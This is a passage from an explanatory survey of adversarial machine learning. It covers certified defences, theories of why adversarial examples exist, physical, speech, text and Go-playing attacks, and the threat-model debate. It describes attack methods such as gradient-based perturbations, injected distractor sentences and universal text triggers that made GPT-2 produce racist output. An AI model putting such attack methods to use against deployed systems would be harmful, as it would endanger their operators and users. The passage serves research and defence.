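p_A is impossible to compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if f assigned all 100,000 copies to that class, the certified radius would be only about 3.8σ. They also trained f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy ones badly.

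At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The last column shows how far an attacker could move each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, while staying within that radius and changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image equally.

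| L2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 2.0 |

As with any L2 limit, the attacker can instead concentrate the change in fewer values. Within a radius of 1.0, they can change 100 values by about 25 each. Adding more noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture, and clean accuracy fell from 67% with a σ of 0.25 to 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

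Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classifying one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but the smoothed classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the predictions for the copies were too evenly split. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. Carmon and colleagues later found that extra unlabelled images also improve certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

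### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one radius. The invisible perturbation in the guacamole cat picture could have an L2 norm of up to about 4, which is larger than every radius in the table. A smoothed classifier would need an L2 radius of about 6 to cover every perturbation within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per colour value. Rotating a picture slightly or adding fog changes many colour values by much more than 4/255, so the guarantee doesn't apply even when the subject is obvious to a person.

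The proof establishes only that the answer is stable, so a smoothed classifier can mislabel an image and still have its answer certified. Outside a test set, nobody may have the correct label to check against.

An attacker may also be able to stop the classifier from answering. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The correct class still has a slight majority, as the theorem guarantees, but the classifier can't confirm this from a limited number of noisy copies, so it abstains. In a content filter, for example, someone would then have to decide whether to let such images through.

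## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist, 2014 to 2026

The linearity argument holds that many tiny changes to an input add up because networks respond almost linearly. It doesn't explain why attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks. If a network were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so the first step would already point in the best direction. Researchers later proposed explanations based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, the amount of training data, the patterns in the data, and the shape of the regions that networks assign to each class.

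### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proposed that in a space with many dimensions, even a tiny error rate puts an error close to almost every point. They used artificial data whose correct labels are always known. The two classes were points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran a gradient attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that its correct label stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

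Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly (at least half), and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √n

Φ⁻¹, which is also used in randomised smoothing, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an accuracy of 99% gives a limit of 2.33 ÷ √500, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the limit to 0.21. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap with 1% of the surface extends to within about 0.10 of the equator.

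The limit is much looser for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of MNIST digits, with an average distance of 1.3 from a digit to the nearest error. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. Geometry would therefore allow about five times as much robustness at a similar error rate. Vulnerability also doesn't always rise with the error rate, since adversarial training produces networks that make more mistakes on ordinary images but are harder to fool.

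*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the theorems that followed. They show that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples if the data are spread out in certain ways, but that these can be avoided if each class occupies a small enough region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the result for spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

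A classifier can be robust even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method based on which training points lie near each other. It makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack. One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks, whose design suited the problem, learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. When the same network was trained on a million points, more than half of its 500 coefficients were wrong. It still made no errors on 20 million random points because the mistakes cancelled out, but an attacker could exploit them.

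### The amount of training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple case, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness. Their two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A single training example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε (an L-infinity attack), reaching the same accuracy requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, and no learning algorithm can do much better. Images with four times as many pixels would need about twice as many examples.

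A linear classifier that learns from one example uses the numbers in that example as its weights, and most of each weight is noise. On an ordinary input, the noise averages out. But an attacker changes every input number in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, so the effects of the noise in all d weights add up. Averaging more training examples reduces the noise.

The experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 47% of new images correctly under attack, about 50 points below its accuracy on training images. Extra training images later improved results on RobustBench, which also fits the account, though the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues forecast suggests that data alone won't be enough.

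The kind of data matters too. In Schmidt and colleagues' second example, every value is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two needs no extra training examples to be robust. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, which helps to explain why defences worked much better on them than on photographs.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

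Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, and features scaled to average zero,

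f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above 0

f is robustly useful if the average of [the lowest y · f(x + d) for any d within the budget] is also above 0

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second. The 900 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are non-robust in this sense. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so the network learns both kinds, and an attacker can reverse the non-robust ones.

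To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. For example, they used a targeted attack to alter a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat until an ordinary network classified it as a deer, then stored the altered picture with the label "deer". They did this for the whole training set, so the pictures looked normal to a person but the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet.

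| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from the simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, with a random target class for each | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, with the same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Both CIFAR-10 results for altered images are far better than guessing, but the 43.7% is more informative. If every bird is labelled "cat" and every cat "deer", a network that learns what the animals look like will call a real cat a deer. The training pictures labelled "cat" all show birds, so a network that learns from them to identify real cats must be using patterns in the perturbation.

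This also explains transfer, since networks that learn from similar images pick up many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

In a second experiment, they altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network matched the labels. Ordinary training on these images gave a network some robustness, which suggests that the data partly cause the vulnerability. The effect is small at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained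 non-robust features.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, with responses from Ilyas and colleagues. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments without a failed attempt. Two who did so, Goh and Nakkiran, had been sceptical at first.

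Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the attack had also added faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, so these traces explain part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the traces don't explain the 43.7%.

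*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment works without any perturbation. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network had learned, whether or not the images are altered. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that this could help the second network only if the first had learned features that work on new images, as they had argued.

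The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack so that each step moved the image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks' answers correct. At a budget of 8/255, the resulting examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own examples, the new network classified 2.5% of normal images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to one network and contain nothing that helps to classify real images. His result also weakens Wallace's explanation, because these labels also came from a trained network, yet the new network learned almost nothing about real images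 from them.

Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On pixel values from −1 to +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed under a change of 0.01, while one that stopped training early was robust.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. A footnote in their paper confirms this, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Their experiments show that fixing the flaws of individual networks won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because the standard attack also exploits patterns that help any network classify accurately.

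Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are by checking whether an adversarial example also changed the answers of four networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting values. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many examples with small perturbations affected only the attacked network, while most with larger perturbations affected the others too. The two kinds also respond differently to slight flips, crops, rotations or recolouring of the picture. After these changes, the network still gave the attacker's label to about 95% of standard examples, but gave the correct label to about 86% of examples built not to transfer.

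### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that no camera would ever produce. To sample this region for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

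dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions. If images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the result is about 1.4.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most images that the network confidently classified as cats looked like noise.

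A toy calculation shows why this might make a network easy to fool. Salvatore and colleagues treated the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions where every value runs from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and the ellipsoid can't close that gap in a direction in which it doesn't extend. With 20 dimensions out of 3,072, the first term is about 509. With 3,060 dimensions, it is 2. In simulations the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gained dimensions. This is still a long way, since a perturbation of 8/255 in every value has a squared length of only about 3. The toy model gets the direction of the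 effect right, but not its size.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250. Their regions were also farther from random noise, with the squared distance rising from almost zero to about 600 as robustness increased. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

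The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because a short distance and a high dimension are partly the same measurement. The search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, and if a tiny change is enough to reach the region, the samples keep nearly all of that variation. All the robust networks also used some form of adversarial training, which could separately lower the dimension and raise the robustness. Training a network directly for a smaller region would be a better test of the theory.

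### Robust classifiers and human perception

If adversarial examples come from differences between networks and people, a robust network might classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

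Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it and another classifier disagree. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given answer. But if one of them had categorised pictures as people do, it would have scored far above 50% and the others would have scored below.

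Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer estimate of the gap because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often.

All 21 classifiers were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human perception than ordinary training would have. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did. For instance, when researchers made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training images, and the generated pictures could be far from those images. The result is also compatible with Salvatore and colleagues'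 theory, which treats a low-dimensional region as necessary for human-like perception but not sufficient. Even their most robust networks were far from the dimension of real photographs.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Too little data leaves noise in a network's weights, which an attacker can exploit even if it corresponds to nothing in real images, as in Nakkiran's examples. More data reduces the noise, but it does not stop a network from relying on fragile patterns that do predict the label. This would explain why the best defences combine extra data with adversarial training, and why CLIP, a model trained to match a huge collection of images with their captions, is still vulnerable.

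A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units, more overlap generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They had only indirect evidence for a full-sized image network, because nobody can yet control the overlap there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't required.

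Despite their paper's title, Gorton and Lewis's theory fits well with that of Ilyas and colleagues. For *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), researchers trained networks on artificial data in which they had chosen which features were robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to store and so less overlap between them.

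Salvatore and colleagues see more of a conflict with Ilyas and colleagues. They object that if fragile features were the only cause of adversarial examples, a robust network would ignore those features, whereas the whole region it assigns to a class shrinks. The objection has some force, because if a network ignored a pattern, images could vary in that pattern without changing class, and the region would if anything grow. But it only counts against the claim that fragile features are the sole cause, which Ilyas and colleagues don't make.

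## Attacks on physical objects, speech, text and game-playing systems, 2016 to 2024

The image attacks described so far assume that the attacker gives the network a file and controls every pixel value in it. To fool a network that gets its images from a camera, an attacker has to alter a real object, and the lighting, viewing angle and camera also affect the pixel values. Speech, text and games limit attackers in other ways. From 2016 on, researchers worked out which attacks were still possible under these limits.

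### Printed pictures

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran Inception v3 on the photographs. They took no steps to make the perturbations survive printing and photography. The table shows the network's accuracy under three attacks, each tested on 102 randomly chosen pictures and allowed to change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

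| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of the altered pictures | Photographs of the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The single-step attack, the crudest, survived printing and photography best, just as it had transferred best between networks. The many-step attacks probably rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy. Printing only pictures that had already fooled the network with at least 80% confidence reduced the share of single-step adversarial examples that stopped working when photographed from 12.5% to 5.1%, but for the attack towards the least likely label, the share rose from 72.2% to 87.5%.

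An attacker can also take the printer and camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and used the network's outputs on the photographs to guide the attack. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The resulting files worked poorly when fed directly to the network, because the attack had optimised them for the camera.

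### Objects seen from many angles

The guacamole cat stopped working when someone rotated the picture slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem by optimising over many views at once. With x for the original, x′ for the altered version and t for a random change of view, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, the attack is

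choose x′ to maximise the average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

A constant, λ (lambda), balances success against the size of the change, as in earlier attacks. At each step, the program averages the gradient over new random views. Later attacks used the same averaging to break defences that altered the image at random. The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time, on average, across 1,000 ImageNet pictures that were randomly rotated by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaled, shifted, brightened or darkened, and covered with noise.

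To attack with a solid object, the attacker changes the colours on its surface but not its shape. Once the program has fixed a viewpoint, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the program can trace the gradient from the image back to the surface. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printers. They then printed a turtle with "rifle" as its randomly chosen target and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. A baseball with "espresso" as its target was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly. The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

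A wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a real stop sign with clearly visible black and white stickers, designed to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. To decide where to place them, they first ran an attack on the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and saw where the changes clustered. They then averaged the loss over simulated changes and real photographs from different distances and angles, and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

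The attack aimed to make the network classify the object as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It succeeded in photographs from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away, though sometimes by a narrow margin (39% to 30% in one case). In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it succeeded in 84.8% of the frames tested.

These figures come from a small network that Eykholt and colleagues trained on 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped each image by hand around the sign. When they cropped the images partly at random, the attack's success rate fell to 70%. A self-driving car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the attack failed against standard detectors, though Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version did fool one. The experiments showed that natural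 variation in viewpoint and lighting is not a reliable defence, but they did not show that stickers would make a car run a stop sign.

### Speech

A speech recogniser has far more possible outputs than an image classifier, because it can produce any sentence. An attacker gains little by making it misspell a word, so Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to make one transcribe a phrase of their choice. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network.

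DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and computes a probability for each character in each frame, including a blank. To get a transcript, it merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks. With "_" for a blank, both "aab__b" and "a_bb_b" become "abb". The attack therefore doesn't need any one sequence of characters, and its loss counts all the sequences that produce the target phrase:

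loss = −log(total probability of all character sequences that reduce to the target phrase)

Carlini and Wagner followed the gradient of this loss back through the whole system to the sound wave, while limiting the loudness of the perturbation. They took 100 speech recordings, chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and made the system output every one exactly. The perturbations were on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so their peak was about 3% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

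The researchers could also make the network transcribe speech from classical music, though this took a louder perturbation (20 decibels below the music). Making it transcribe nothing was easiest, with perturbations more than 45 decibels below the speech. An attacker could therefore hide a command in a song or prevent software from transcribing a conversation.

The single-step attack could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. Moving in its direction lowered the loss only at first, whereas taking many small steps produced the target phrase. This is further evidence against linearity as a general explanation of adversarial examples.

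The attack required white-box access and stopped working when the researchers played the recordings through a loudspeaker. Earlier hidden voice commands had worked through the air, but they were new sounds, not small changes to an existing recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote that people could easily hear the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. They hid theirs behind louder sounds in the recording and still produced the chosen sentence every time. They also made perturbations that survived simulated room conditions, which is weaker evidence than a test in a real room. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, did not need white-box access for a simpler task. They attacked a speech classifier without knowing its parameters or design and got the label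 they wanted 87% of the time.

### Text

An attacker can change a pixel's value from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but text has no such small steps. No word lies halfway between "Prague" and "Chicago", and replacing one with the other changes the sentence's meaning, so the original answer may no longer be right. The closest equivalent to an invisible perturbation would be a paraphrase, but in 2017 programs could not paraphrase reliably.

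Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the original text alone and added a sentence to it, much as spammers had added good words. They used SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. The added sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program

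- replaced key words with related ones or opposites, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign"
- picked a false answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park"
- combined the two into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Paid workers then corrected the sentences' grammar and removed any that contradicted the right answer. The attack tried up to five versions on the model and kept the one that made its answer worst.

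Jia and Liang measured performance with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Adding one approved sentence chosen at random, without querying the model, still reduced the average to about 47%. When the attacker instead searched for any ten words that confused the model, whether or not they made sense, the average for four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%.

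People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the main attack, mostly because it kept the worst result from several attempts and so also counted their ordinary mistakes. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2%. When the four main models answered incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

Jia and Liang describe this weakness in question-answering models as the opposite of the one in image classifiers. An image classifier changes its answer when nothing important has changed, whereas the question-answering models kept treating a sentence as relevant after its meaning had changed. Both kinds of model relied on a pattern that usually predicts the answer, which for question answering was the words a sentence shares with the question.

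Training on such sentences raised one model's score under the attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers used in training.

Gradients can still guide an attack on text, as *HotFlip* (2017) showed for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. The gradient contains a slope for every entry in the list, including those for characters that aren't in the text. Swapping two characters lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so

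predicted change in loss = slope for the new character − slope for the old character

If the slope is 0.2 for the current "o" and 0.9 for "a", changing "o" to "a" should raise the loss by about 0.7. A single gradient calculation can therefore rank every possible swap at every position. The prediction is approximate because a swap is a large change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes how the attack combines several swaps using a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising sets of changes and extends each one. *OutFlip* (2021) gives the same formula for whole words and requires the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

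Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for "triggers", short sequences of words that would work as an attack when added to any input. They are the textual counterpart of universal perturbations. In one test, models had to recognise that the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. Adding a trigger reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another trigger made a reading-comprehension model give the same violent answer to 72% of "why" questions in the SQuAD dataset. A third made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produce racist text after harmless openings. Wallace and colleagues built the triggers with white-box access to one model, but the triggers also transferred to others, partly because models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts.

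Many triggers were ungrammatical, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can easily catch them. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already described successful triggers that looked natural to people. Searching for harmful word sequences later became a way to attack chatbots.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

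Some neural networks choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and the resulting rule is called a policy. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reported that small changes to the screen image interfered with policies that played Atari video games. In practice, an attacker can rarely alter the image another player sees.

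In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues limited the attacker to playing as an opponent in the game. They used simulated humanoid robots whose policies other researchers had trained by self-play, in which each robot practises against earlier versions of its opponent. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against a fixed copy of the runner, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had.

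The adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position. The normal blocker's win rate rose to 78%, but the runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, which showed that the adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

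In a sumo game, where a player that falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary players against the other two. It also did much worse when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the opponent then observes fewer numbers that the adversary can influence (15 instead of 24), but four-legged bodies may also be more stable.

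Retraining the runner against both the adversary and the normal blocker reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. However, the new adversary had to physically trip the runner, so retraining had helped against attacks that worked only by confusing the runner.

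### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were poor athletes by human standards, so a lack of skill might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and gets stronger as it examines more positions per move.

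Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They had gray-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. A simple ban on early passing stopped this attack completely.

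The researchers then trained an adversary against the version of KataGo protected by the ban on passing, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary exploits a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the ban.

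| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search helps but is too slow to be a practical defence. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

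People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the method to beat four more leading Go programs. The automated adversary had won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two of those programs, so people were better at adapting the method to a new opponent.

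### Three defences that failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

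Another defence ran for nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The remaining defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players.

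| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
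| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But the program trained for nine rounds still failed on new kinds of ring, although a person who has learned to handle one kind can easily handle the others.

The failures of the Go program KataGo show that superhuman average skill does not guarantee reliable play in the worst case, even in a game where robustness should have been easy to achieve. KataGo is far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and becoming harder to exploit doesn't conflict with the aim of winning. Self-play improves a program against opponents like itself, which may never create the positions an attacker looks for. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues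 consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness.

Later work does not appear to have changed the result. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% as evidence that such systems are vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, because learning to resist a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might reveal weaknesses such as the rings without anyone pointing them out.

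## The dispute over whether the research addressed real threats, 2017 to 2023

By 2018, most papers on defences for image classifiers used the same threat model. The attacker gets a random image from the test data and may change it by no more than a small budget ε. Many researchers presented this work as a contribution to security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found more than fifty papers that used these rules, but no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to follow them. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to establish the rules with his own work in 2014.

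### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems normal to a person | Wearing a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
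| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

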